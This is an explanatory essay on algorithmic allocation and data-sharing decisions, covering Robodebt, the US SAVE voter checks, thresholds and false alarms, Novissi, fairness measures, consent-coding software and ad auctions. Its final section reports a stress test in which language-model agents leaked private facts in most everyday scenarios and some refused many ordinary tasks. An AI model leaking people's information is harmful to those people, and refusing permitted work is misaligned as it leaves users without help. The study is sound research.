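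The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, three years before the government stopped raising debts from income averages alone. Whiteford says in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he warned about averaging in 2017 and thought at the time that officials couldn't possibly have used it.

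A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former judge, reported in July 2023. Its report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", which Prime Minister Albanese quoted in his statement on the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission's witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

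The Federal Court has approved two settlements. The first, in June 2021, was worth A$112 million, on top of cancelled and refunded debts. The Royal Commission then revealed evidence that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and in 2024 two of the people affected sought to reopen the case. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more without admitting liability, with A$475 million for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the court approved this on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered. The first payments should reach them between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who asked for an individual assessment may wait until mid-2028 or later.

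The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the A$1.73 billion in debts that Robodebt had raised. The scheme's damaging calculation was a division by 26, which required no machine learning.

### Joining federal records in the United States

The US government joined records on a larger scale in 2025, this time to check whether voters were citizens. It built on SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) system that agencies had used since 1986 to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. In March, President Trump signed an executive order directing DHS to give state and local officials a way to verify voters' citizenship and the Social Security Administration to open its records for the purpose. The two agencies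 signed an agreement on 15 May and launched the new SAVE a week later.

Sooknanan, the federal judge who heard the legal challenge, describes three changes to SAVE in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). SAVE now covered citizens born in the United States, most of whom it previously could not look up. It could search Social Security records by full number or just the last four digits. Officials could also upload a list of people instead of checking them one at a time.

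A county official uploads a spreadsheet of names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. SAVE passes them to the Social Security Administration, whose computers report whether each field matches and return a code for citizenship. If the code suggests that someone is not a citizen and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches further federal systems, and a person reviews the responses. Otherwise SAVE reports that the voter is a citizen, that the voter has died, or that more information is needed. When SAVE can't confirm citizenship, the official is to contact the voter and ask for proof under the standard agreement.

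A correctly linked record can still be out of date. Someone who gets a Social Security card as an immigrant and later becomes a citizen doesn't have to tell the agency until she wants a new card or claims a benefit. Her record shows her status when she last dealt with Social Security, but the election official needs her current status. In internal documents from 2025, DHS warned that gaps in this data could produce false results. As with Robodebt, the person has to correct an inference that officials drew from a record made for another purpose.

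Officials had scanned at least 67 million registrations by September 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database*. Travis County in Texas investigated 97 voters whom SAVE had flagged as apparent non-citizens and found that at least 10% and probably up to 21% were citizens. Most of the flags may have been right, and a small sample from a county that opposed the system in court doesn't give an error rate for all 67 million registrations. But Sooknanan found that some citizens had already lost their registrations after SAVE wrongly flagged them.

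### What the courts decided

On 22 June 2026 Sooknanan struck down the new SAVE. She held that it violated the Social Security Act, which bans disclosing Social Security numbers and related records, and the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts sharing between agencies and requires public notice of changes. Congress had passed the Privacy Act after an outcry over plans for a national data centre. DHS and the Social Security Administration had launched the new system without publishing a notice or inviting comments.

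The government asked to keep using SAVE during its appeal. In *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused by two votes to one, partly because the government had raised its main arguments only after losing. Three weeks later, on 25 September, the Supreme Court granted the request by six votes to three.

The dispute depends on a 1996 immigration law that forbids any official or agency to restrict the sending of citizenship information to DHS, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the majority reasoned that Congress must therefore have authorised DHS to request and receive the information despite the privacy laws. Justice Jackson argued in dissent that the 1996 law applies only to restrictions imposed by officials, and that the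 privacy laws themselves impose this one. The majority called that distinction illusory. It decided only that the government would probably win, so the appeal continues and SAVE's legality remains unsettled.

SAVE is one part of a wider effort. Reichmann's *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms* describes a separate "data lake" at the US immigration agency that holds millions of Americans' Social Security numbers and their tax, employment and medical records. Reuters' *How Trump's noncitizen voter lists could affect the midterms* (2026) reports that DHS also collected full or partial voter rolls from at least 47 states and matched them against federal databases. In October the Justice Department used the results to demand that California set aside the ballots of about 20,000 "likely" non-citizens until it had verified them.

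According to Outlook India's *Trump Noncitizen Voter Lists* (2026), an immigrant-rights group filed an analysis in court that could not find 42% of those names on California's current voter files. Old registrations would explain some of the missing names, and the analysts may have overlooked some genuine matches. Even so, a list with so many unmatched names was a poor basis for holding back ballots, and federal courts refused to order California to withhold them.

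Two further rulings went against the government that autumn. Joffe-Block, in *The Trump administration's voter roll crusade could continue* (2026), reports that in October a federal judge in Washington struck down the Justice Department's project of collecting unredacted voter rolls to compare with federal databases. The night before the November election, another judge held that neither the Justice Department nor DHS had statutory authority to send election officials lists of supposed non-citizens, and that doing so violated the Privacy Act. These rulings may be compatible with the Supreme Court's order, because under SAVE a state asks about its own voters and the 1996 law requires DHS to answer. California, however, had refused to hand over its unredacted rolls and received a list anyway.

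## Turning records into an allocation

Once the county has joined the right records, its model can estimate Ruth Dale's chance of a hospital stay within a year, which is 34%. To turn that score into hours of care, somebody still has to choose the threshold at which the award goes up, and decide what to do if more people reach it than the county can pay for.

### Choosing the threshold

Take a council that can either investigate a benefit claim or leave it alone. Let p be the probability that the claim is wrong, B the gain from investigating a wrong claim, and C the loss from investigating a correct one. Investigating pays, on average, when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

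p > C/(B + C).

Suppose the council recovers £1,000 from each wrong claim and spends £100 of staff time on each investigation. B is then £900 and C is £100, so the council should investigate any claim with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. But an investigation also harms an honest claimant, who has to find old bank statements and may wait weeks for her money. If the council values that harm at £500, C rises to £600 and the threshold to 40%.

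People at the council have to set the £500 themselves, because no dataset records how much a claimant's trouble should count against public money. If they use the 10% threshold, they value that trouble at nothing. B is also a value judgement, since they could choose to include the claimants whom an investigation deters from cheating.

The formula can also be used to work out the ratio of gain to loss that a threshold implies. Ruth's county gives ten hours of care at 30% or above, which makes sense if the gain from a correct ten-hour award is about 2.3 times the loss from an unnecessary one (0.7/0.3). At 35% the ratio is about 1.9. The managers may never have thought about either ratio, but an agent that raises the threshold to 35% changes it on their behalf.

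Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, derives a more general result about groups of people with identical data. Once people have decided how to score each correct and incorrect decision, the best decision for such a group depends only on the share of its members who have the outcome in question. Recht calls this "metrical determinism". The calculation leaves no room for judgement because people have already exercised it in choosing the scores.

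All this assumes that the probabilities are right. When a calibrated model gives claims a 10% chance of being wrong, about one in ten of them are wrong. A model can lose its calibration when it is used on a different population. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Public Safety Assessment, an American tool for deciding whether to hold defendants before trial. Its developers used 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, but in some places that use the tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. Courts there detain too many people because the thresholds were set for a much higher risk.

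### False alarms

Even a model that looks accurate can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 2% of 100,000 claims are incorrect, and a model catches 80% of the incorrect ones and flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 1,600 incorrect claims and 4,900 correct ones.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
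| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Only about 25% of the flags (1,600 of 6,500) are right. There are 49 correct claims for every wrong one, so mistakenly flagging a small share of the correct claims produces more flags than catching most of the wrong ones. If only 0.5% of claims were wrong, about 7% of the same model's flags would be right.

Whether 25% is good enough depends on B and C. With the council's first figures, investigating the 1,600 correct flags gains £1.44 million and investigating the 4,900 false ones loses £490,000, a net gain of £950,000. If each false alarm costs £600 instead, the result is a net loss of £1.5 million.

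The harm a false alarm does also depends on what happens after the flag. An investigator who asks for a bank statement can clear most honest claimants fairly quickly, unless she defers to the flag. If a computer stops payment instead, those claimants have no income until they prove their claims were right. Robodebt put people in a similar position when it turned mismatched records into debts.

### When the budget sets the threshold

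If the council has enough staff for only 1,000 investigations, it has to rank the claims by score and investigate the top 1,000, so the threshold is the thousandth claim's score. Similarly, if the county can afford 200 ten-hour awards and 300 people score above 30%, whether Ruth gets one depends on how the other applicants score.

A ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so B and C no longer affect it if they are the same for everyone. They still affect how large the budget should be. If the thousandth claim has a 60% chance of being wrong, and claims are worth investigating when that chance is above 40%, the council is leaving worthwhile investigations undone.

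Strict ranking can also create disparities between groups that nobody meant to rank. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, simulated the allocation of permanent housing using counts of people in a large North American city's shelters. One rule housed all families before any single adults, and the other reserved 70% of the housing for families and 30% for single adults. With enough housing for 5% of the shelter population, strict ranking housed 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of everyone else, because refugee claimants were more often in families.

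That gap is about one percentage point, but it gives refugee claimants a 26% better chance. Reserving shares for both categories cut the relative advantage to 13%. Moon and Guha show that under strict ranking, such ratios can become extremely large when resources are very scarce. If one group has a 40% chance and another has 1%, the first is 40 times as likely to get help. If both chances rise by one percentage point, the ratio falls to about 20, although the gap is still 39 points.

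Moon and Guha argue that officials may look at the small absolute gap while people waiting for a home notice the large relative one. This is plausible, though a simulation can't show what people in shelters notice. Their argument also doesn't settle which rule is better. If families should come first, the gap follows from a priority that the city can defend, and reserving 30% for single adults means housing fewer families. Moon and Guha acknowledge that the 70:30 split was arbitrary.

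### Who is worst off and who would benefit

Anyone who ranks Ruth by her risk of a hospital stay is assuming that extra care would most help the people at highest risk. Suppose another applicant has severe heart failure and a 60% chance of a hospital stay. Ten hours of care instead of four would reduce his risk to 58% and Ruth's from 34% to 20%. Ranking by benefit instead of risk would put Ruth ahead of him, because the six extra hours prevent seven times as many hospital stays when they go to people like her.

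The choice depends on the aim. A county that wants to prevent hospital stays should rank by benefit, while one that thinks the sickest people have the strongest claim may prefer to rank by risk. But managers who rank by risk because that is what their model predicts are adopting an aim without deciding whether it is the right one.

Predicting benefit is much harder. Past records show what happened to each person with the care they got, but not what would have happened with different care. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that predicted a lower readmission risk for patients with asthma, because doctors had been sending them to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk. A manager who used the scores to decide who needed intensive care would have turned away the people it was helping. To measure the benefit of home care, the county could give some applicants ten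 hours and others four at random, then compare hospital stays a year later. That takes time, and some frail people would get less care during the trial.

Some decisions may need only a prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose argument Wang and colleagues discuss, give the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't change the chance of rain, and everybody knows how an umbrella helps if it rains. Wang and colleagues found no real policy problem as simple as this.

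Models also often predict a stand-in for need. Wang and colleagues cite Optum's ImpactPro, which selects patients for an extra-care programme by predicting their healthcare costs. People who have trouble getting healthcare have lower costs, so even a perfect prediction of costs would overlook some patients who need help.

### Better predictions or a larger budget

An agency that wants to find the people who are worst off can improve its predictive model or pay staff to screen more people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares the two options. It measures a model's quality by R², the share of the variation in people's outcomes that the model explains, which is 0 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one. Its prediction-access ratio divides the gain from screening slightly more people by the gain from an equally small rise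 in R². If the ratio is 2, the agency should screen more people unless screening another 1% of the population costs more than twice as much as raising R² by 0.01.

In the mathematical model, where outcomes and errors follow bell curves, the ratio is at least 1 over a wide range of conditions, for example when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is 3% to 50% of people, and the agency screens no more people than the group contains. Better prediction matters most when the predictive model is nearly useless, or when it is nearly perfect and the agency can screen exactly as many people as it needs to find.

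They then trained a model on German employment records to predict how long new jobseekers would stay out of work. The data covered 274,515 people, and about 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, the legal definition of long-term unemployment. The model's R² was only 0.15, which is typical for predictions of this kind. Screening the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells found 28% of the long-term unemployed, nearly three times as many as random selection would. Screening 25% found 56%. To reach three quarters of them, the agency would have to screen about 40% of jobseekers, which is the 15% it was looking for plus another 25 points to make up for the model's errors.

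A simpler model, a four-level decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper, did nearly as well. It found between 1% and 8% fewer of the people at risk. An agency could make up the difference by seeing a few more jobseekers, and caseworkers could explain the tree to anyone who asked.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that screening somebody who doesn't need help does no harm. That is reasonable for an interview with a job adviser but false for a fraud investigation, where screening more people means accusing more honest ones. Their measure also doesn't cover what happens after the agency finds someone. If the agency has no training places to offer, finding more people at risk does little for them.

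### Novissi: finding poor people by phone

In April 2020 Togo launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme, because lockdowns had stopped many people from working. The government had no register of poor households and no time to build one. It first paid informal workers around the capital, whom it identified by the occupations listed on the voter roll, and then wanted to reach poor people in the countryside.

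*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes the method the researchers developed for the rural programme. They first averaged public wealth estimates over each canton, the smallest administrative area. These estimates covered every 2.4-kilometre square of Togo and came from applying machine learning to satellite images. The government had decided to pay people in the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons.

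The second step selected individuals. A phone survey with 8,915 usable responses measured how poor subscribers were, and a model learned which patterns of phone use were associated with poverty. The model then estimated other subscribers' wealth from their phone companies' records. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) reports that these records contain both phone numbers, the time, the amount and both people's balances for each mobile-money transfer. People chose the cantons and set the budget, which covered 29% of residents. The software selected those with the lowest estimated wealth, who received about US$10 every two weeks on their phones.

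Aiken and colleagues compared their model with other ways of finding the poorest 29%, in the rural programme and in a simulated national one.

| Method | Poorest 29% missed, rural programme | Poorest 29% missed, national simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
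| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers, the original rule | 78% | 76% |
| Formula using a full household survey | No data | 37% |

In the rural programme, the phone model did better than any other method Togo could have used at the time. It still missed more than half of the poorest people, and for each one it missed, somebody less poor got the money. In the national simulation, a rule that paid farm workers did slightly better than the model. A full household survey would have done much better than either, but Togo didn't have one.

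The rural comparison may also slightly favour the phone model. The phone survey did not measure what people spent, so the researchers estimated poverty with a formula that captures about 48% of the variation in consumption. They trained the model to predict this estimate and judged all the methods against it.

Most potential applicants in the eligible areas never received a score because they didn't register. About 40% tried, and 72% of those eventually succeeded, so only about 29% registered. Using a model or phone records that were about 18 months old reduced the share of payments that reached the right people by 10–14%, which eliminated most of the model's advantage over choosing recipients by area.

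Later results are mixed. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, reports a study in Afghanistan that combined phone records with survey answers to find households eligible for an anti-poverty programme. Given one eligible and one ineligible household, the combined model would rank them correctly 78% of the time, compared with 70% for the phone model in rural Togo.

The researchers also ran a randomised trial of the payments in Togo's Savanes region, with 49,083 people, according to J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*. In *Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues report that surveys found better food security and mental health among people who got the money, but predictions from phone data did not show similar gains. Phone records could help to find poor people, but the researchers still needed surveys to measure whether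 the cash had helped them.

### Measuring fairness

Aiken and colleagues also found that, among the households they could match to phone records, the phone model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. But in rural areas only 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men. A test of the model's errors can't detect this difference, because people without a phone have no score.

Even among people with scores, different measures of fairness can conflict. For example, two groups might each have 1,000 claimants, with 100 wrong claims in the first group and 200 in the second. If a model catches 80% of the wrong claims in each group, and half of its flags in each are right, it treats the groups equally by both measures.

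| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims caught | 80 of 100 | 160 of 200 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 80 of 900 (9%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |

An honest person in the second group is more than twice as likely to face an investigation. No adjustment can make all three measures equal across the groups while their rates of wrong claims differ, unless the model makes no errors. If the council raises the threshold for the second group to lower that group's false-alarm rate, it will catch fewer of the group's wrong claims. Wang and colleagues conclude that choosing a measure of fairness is a political decision, and that developers who call their tools fair rarely explain which measure they chose.

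Removing sensitive facts from the data doesn't prevent discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, imagines an employer that defines a good worker as one who is rarely late. If immigrants tend to live further from work, this definition disadvantages them even if the data doesn't include anyone's birthplace.

Amsterdam had this problem with Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications that staff should investigate for errors or fraud. Guo, Geiger and Braun describe it in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The developers chose a type of model that staff could inspect. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender,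 nationality and age. The developers trained it on the results of past investigations, which contained no evidence about people whom caseworkers had never investigated.

When the city tested the first version, it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The developers reduced this gap by changing how much weight different past cases had in training. In 2023 the city tried the new version on about 1,600 real applications, and it was instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. The model also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city ended the project that November.

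With so few applications, chance may explain part of the reversal. But the city had hoped the system would be fairer and more effective than its caseworkers, and the pilot gave no good evidence that it was either. The tests on past cases had not predicted how the model would behave with new applicants.

### The case against predicting individuals

Wang and colleagues think such failures are normal. They object to what they call predictive optimisation, in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and an institution uses the prediction to decide what happens to them. Novissi falls just outside this definition because it estimated present poverty, but several of the objections also apply to it.

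"Against Predictive Optimization" collects 47 examples and checks eight important ones for seven flaws. The eight include the Allegheny child-welfare score and COMPAS, which American courts use to assess defendants. Four of the flaws have already come up: predicting risk instead of benefit, predicting a stand-in for the real goal, using data from different people or places, and making unequal errors across groups. The fifth is that people's lives are hard to predict. COMPAS had access to 137 facts about each defendant, yet a simple formula using two facts was almost as accurate.

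Another flaw is that people need an explanation and a real chance to appeal mistakes, but both take staff time, which organizations usually buy the software partly to save. Finally, people change their behavior in response to a score. One proposal would have allocated kidneys partly by how long each patient was expected to live after a transplant. This would have favored patients whose kidneys failed young, giving people with kidney disease a reason to neglect their health.

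Wang and colleagues report concrete or partial evidence of all seven flaws in all eight systems. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show how they avoided the flaws. The evidence is uneven, since "partial" can mean a study of a similar system or the researchers' own analysis. It shows that the flaws are common, but not how much harm they do or whether the institution would have made better decisions without the software.

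The main reply is that a council will still have to choose whom to help if it scraps its model, and officials make mistakes too. Recht reviews a century of comparisons between statistical rules and expert judgement. In one analysis of 136 predictions, the rules were clearly more accurate in 46%, the two were about equal in 48%, and experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. The rules can be very simple. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 yes-or-no factors and added up the points. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, only one reoffended after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

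This is strong evidence against replacing a model with an official's hunch, but Recht limits what it proves. The comparisons cover questions with a few possible answers, give people and models the same data, and judge them by their average success. They don't cover what Ruth's caseworker did when she learned about the nights, which weren't in the county's data. And if the county is wrong to rank people by risk, a more accurate ranking doesn't fix the mistake.

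Besides an official's judgement, the alternatives to a model include simple rules and lotteries. For example, Togo could have paid farm workers, and a German job centre could use a one-page decision tree. Wang and colleagues also suggest partial lotteries, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has the same chance. A lottery would suit applicants whose scores are too close for the model to separate reliably, but it would be a poor way to choose between Ruth and somebody who can manage at home without help.

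Because the best alternative varies, the burden of proof that Wang and colleagues propose seems reasonable for decisions this serious, as long as the institution also tests what it would do otherwise. Amsterdam did this with Smart Check, comparing the model with its caseworkers on real applications before relying on it. The model was no better, so the city went back to the caseworkers, who have their own biases that ending the pilot did not correct.

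## Letting software decide who may use the data

Ruth Dale's county could score her only because the hospital had agreed to share its record of falls. Managers at the two organisations made that decision themselves. Elsewhere, software makes such decisions or helps with them. Some programs check whether a researcher's request fits the consent patients gave. Advertising exchanges send details about a web user to companies that might want to show her an advert. Language-model assistants acting for a user choose what to tell other people.

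### Consent forms in code

People who give DNA or health records to a study sign a consent form, which may limit later use to a purpose such as cancer research. When another researcher asks for the data, a data access committee reads the request and decides whether the consent form allows it. The wording is often ambiguous. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili and colleagues, 2021) reports that some committees took a ban on "commercial use" to exclude companies altogether, while others took it to exclude commercial purposes, whoever pursued them.

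The Data Use Ontology replaces such wording with standard codes. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, a standards body, approved it in 2019. Its permission codes specify the research donors agreed to and form a hierarchy. General research includes health, medical or biomedical research, which includes research on a specific disease. Other codes, called modifiers, add conditions such as non-commercial use only or approval by an ethics committee.

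The Broad Institute, a genomics research centre in Massachusetts, built the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS) to compare the codes on a dataset with the codes on a request. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* that a requested purpose matches if it is the permitted purpose or a narrower kind of it. For example, if donors agreed only to non-commercial health research, a non-commercial team's request to study melanoma, a skin cancer, would match.

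| Donors' consent | University's request | Drug company's request |
|---|---|---|
| Health, medical or biomedical research | Melanoma research, which falls within health research: match | Melanoma research: match |
| Non-commercial use only | Non-commercial: match | Commercial: no match |
| Result | Approve | Refuse |

Consent extends down the hierarchy to narrower purposes, but not up to broader ones. If the donors had agreed only to melanoma research, the software would refuse a team studying cancer in general.

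DUOS compares codes that people have chosen. Researchers code their own projects, so a drug company that coded its study as non-commercial would pass the check. Someone must also translate old consent forms into codes. The ontology has separate codes for non-commercial use and for use by not-for-profit bodies, so whoever codes an old ban on "commercial use" has to decide which the donors meant. A committee used to decide this for each request, but with DUOS one person can decide it for every later request, much as programmers settle the meaning of a benefits law when they turn it into code.

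### How often DUOS agrees with a committee

In *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight*, Cabili and colleagues (2021) tested DUOS on datasets from the Broad Institute. They could code 118 of 123 consent restrictions and all 52 research proposals, and DUOS's decisions matched the human committee's every time. Rahimzadeh and colleagues report that the comparison covered 51 requests. With a sample that small, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 6%.

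Later pilots at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) fit that range. *Facilitating Efficient and Compliant Data Access Management Through DUOS*, a page from the NIH's genome institute (NHGRI), reports 95% agreement on new requests. An agreement rate doesn't show which side was right in the other 5%, or whether the mistakes were wrong approvals or wrong refusals. The difference matters because a researcher can appeal a wrong refusal, but the committee can't easily recover data it released by mistake.

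Most NIH consent restrictions would fit the codes. In *Aligning NIH's existing data use restrictions to the GA4GH DUO standard*, Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues (2023) matched 93% of 3,575 restrictions in the main NIH genetics database to the codes, with committee experts settling the doubtful ones. Another 3% fitted partly. Many of the rest named an area of research, such as ageing or the human microbiome, where the codes call for a disease, and others named a loose group of disorders.

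Lawson and Cabili count over 200,000 datasets with ontology codes worldwide, but this total may overstate adoption because 203,900 of them belong to one Japanese biobank network that treats every sample as a separate dataset. The other organisations had about 2,500 between them.

DUOS could decide on its own, but Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe it as making suggestions to a committee, which still votes. Once a request is approved, DUOS automatically opens the data to the researcher, according to *Streamlining Data Access*, a post from Terra, the Broad Institute's research platform. Researchers can now use DUOS to request data on AnVIL, the genome institute's data platform. Under the standard access procedures that NIH introduced on 1 November 2025, committees of people still review how researchers will use the data.

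Committee members seem to want people to keep a role in these decisions. *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* (2024) reports on interviews with 13 of them, all of whom rejected full automation. Some said they ask researchers to explain their purpose, and one pointed out that committees include community members because a scientifically sound project can raise other concerns. They have an interest in keeping their role, but their objection is a good one, because the codes record what donors permitted and don't show whether the applicant is qualified or whether a permitted study could harm the donors' community.

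Lawson and Ghanaim's team plan to automate in stages, starting with data that donors released for general research. About 1,400 of the roughly 3,600 sets of consent terms in the NIH database cover such data. Software can safely match requests to these terms because they contain so few restrictions. But that also means most of the protection comes from the committee's other questions, so it wouldn't be safe to drop the committee even if software did the matching.

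### Auctions that send the data to everyone

DUOS helps a committee with one request at a time. Online advertising releases personal data on a far larger scale, without anyone reviewing individual cases. When someone opens a web page or an app, an exchange may auction the advertising space while the page loads. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, describes this process, which the industry calls real-time bidding.

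The exchange builds a bid request, a message describing the advertising space and the person who will see it, and sends it to the bidders' computers. The technical standard requires only an identifier and a description of the space. The request can also include the address of the page, the person's IP address, the phone's advertising identifier, its latitude and longitude, and labels that other companies have attached to the person. According to *Reassessing where real time bidding fits into the risk landscape*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the location can be accurate to a few metres and the labels often include inferred health conditions or political interests.

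The standard's example gives bidders 120 milliseconds to reply. Each bidder's software returns either a price and an advert or nothing, and the exchange then picks the winner. By that point the exchange has made an allocation decision, giving the space to one company, and a use decision, giving the data to every company that received the request. Losing bidders keep their copies unless a contract stops them.

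Software also chooses which companies receive each request. Exchanges limit how many requests they send each bidder, and in April 2026 Amazon donated a tool to the industry's standards body that lets bidders tell exchanges which requests not to send. The aim is to save computing costs, though this could also reduce how much personal data circulates. A person's data may therefore go to fewer companies because her attention is worth little to advertisers, regardless of her privacy preferences.

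### Counting the requests

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL, 2022) estimated that these auctions expose the average American's online activity and location 747 times a day, and the average European's 376 times. The total was 178 trillion exposures a year in the two regions, but outsiders can't easily check the estimate because the ICCL didn't name the source of its industry data. In January 2025 the ICCL and EPIC, an American privacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that Google alone sent out about 31 billion broadcasts a day about people in the United States (roughly 90 per resident).

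More recently, DataBeat, an advertising analytics company, estimated that exchanges filled about two advertising spaces for every 1,000 bid requests in May 2026, according to PPC Land. Bidders often receive requests for the same space by several routes, so the number of requests overstates how many separate moments of a person's life they describe. Even so, almost all of the requests pass on personal data without resulting in a sale.

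Some companies profit from data they receive in ad auctions they lose. The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla, a data broker, collected more than 500 million advertising identifiers with precise locations between January 2018 and June 2020, partly from such auctions. An order the FTC finalised in January 2025 bars the company from collecting data from ad exchanges for any purpose except bidding. One commissioner dissented, arguing that breaking a contract with another business isn't necessarily unfair to consumers.

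### A consent signal that travels with the data

In Europe, cookie pop-ups often record visitors' answers in a consent string, a short code that goes into the bid request. IAB Europe, the advertising industry's association, runs the framework behind these strings. Bidders can see from the string what a person agreed to, but it arrives in the same message as the person's data, so a company that ignores the string still has the data.

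European authorities have found problems with this arrangement but have not stopped it. In June 2019 the UK's data protection regulator found that bid requests could include sensitive data about health or politics, and that contracts did not seem an appropriate way to control how recipients used that data. Belgium's regulator fined IAB Europe €250,000 in February 2022 after finding that the framework did not give companies a valid legal basis for using people's data.

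The Belgian Market Court narrowed IAB Europe's legal responsibility in May 2025, holding that the association shares responsibility for the consent strings but not for what companies do with the rest of the bid request. This leaves thousands of separate companies responsible for that use, and a visitor who clicks "accept" has little chance of finding out which of them hold her data. The Irish Commercial Court began hearing the ICCL's case against Microsoft's auction system in June 2026.

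In the United States, a settlement that a court approved in March 2026 requires Google to let users remove their user and device identifiers and IP addresses from its bid requests. Removing them works better than a consent string, because a bidder can't misuse an identifier it never receives. But the control protects only people who know to switch it on.

### When a disclosure is appropriate

A list of permitted purposes suits research data, and a yes-or-no signal can be barely adequate for an advert, but neither helps much when an assistant writes an email for someone. Almost any fact could be appropriate or inappropriate to include, depending on the reader. Most research on this problem uses contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting in which the information was first shared.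 Those norms depend on what the information is, who sends and receives it, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence.

Ruth tells her caseworker that she needs help at night. If the caseworker passes this on to the care agency, she is sharing it for the reason Ruth told her. If she passes it to a company that sells burglar alarms, she isn't, although the fact is the same. Marking it "secret" would block both disclosures, and marking it "public" would allow both.

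The theory helps less when people disagree about the norm or none exists. For example, a son who manages his mother's care may expect to hear about her bad nights, but she may not want him told. An assistant that handles her messages has to act on one view or the other. That means choosing a rule as well as deciding a case, which gives the assistant a little aim-level autonomy.

### Testing assistants on everyday tasks

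Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 language-model agents on 117 scenarios in a simulated workspace with six apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. The scenarios involved no attacker. Each gave the agent an ordinary request, such as sending a colleague the list of office supplies, and contained some facts the message had to include and others it had to leave out. An agent counted as leaking if it included any of the forbidden facts.

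On average the agents leaked in 67.9% of scenarios. The table gives results for five of them.

| Agent | Included everything needed | Leaked something | Refused | Leaked when it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 14% | 2% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44% | 19% | 42% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 46% | 15% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 64% | 83% | 3% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 98% | 0% | 98% |

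The last column matters because an agent can avoid leaking data by refusing the task. GPT-5.4 leaked only slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.7 overall, but refused 42% of the tasks. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on training models to disclose information more carefully, addresses this problem by also reporting the leak rate among helpful answers alone.

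A search program repeatedly altered everyday scenarios and favoured those in which other models finished the task and leaked something, so these rates don't measure how often assistants leak in ordinary use. Goel and Gurevych therefore treat the results as a stress test that compares agents. Among agents that did most of the tasks well, leak rates ranged from 14% to 98%, and the agent that completed the most tasks also leaked most often.

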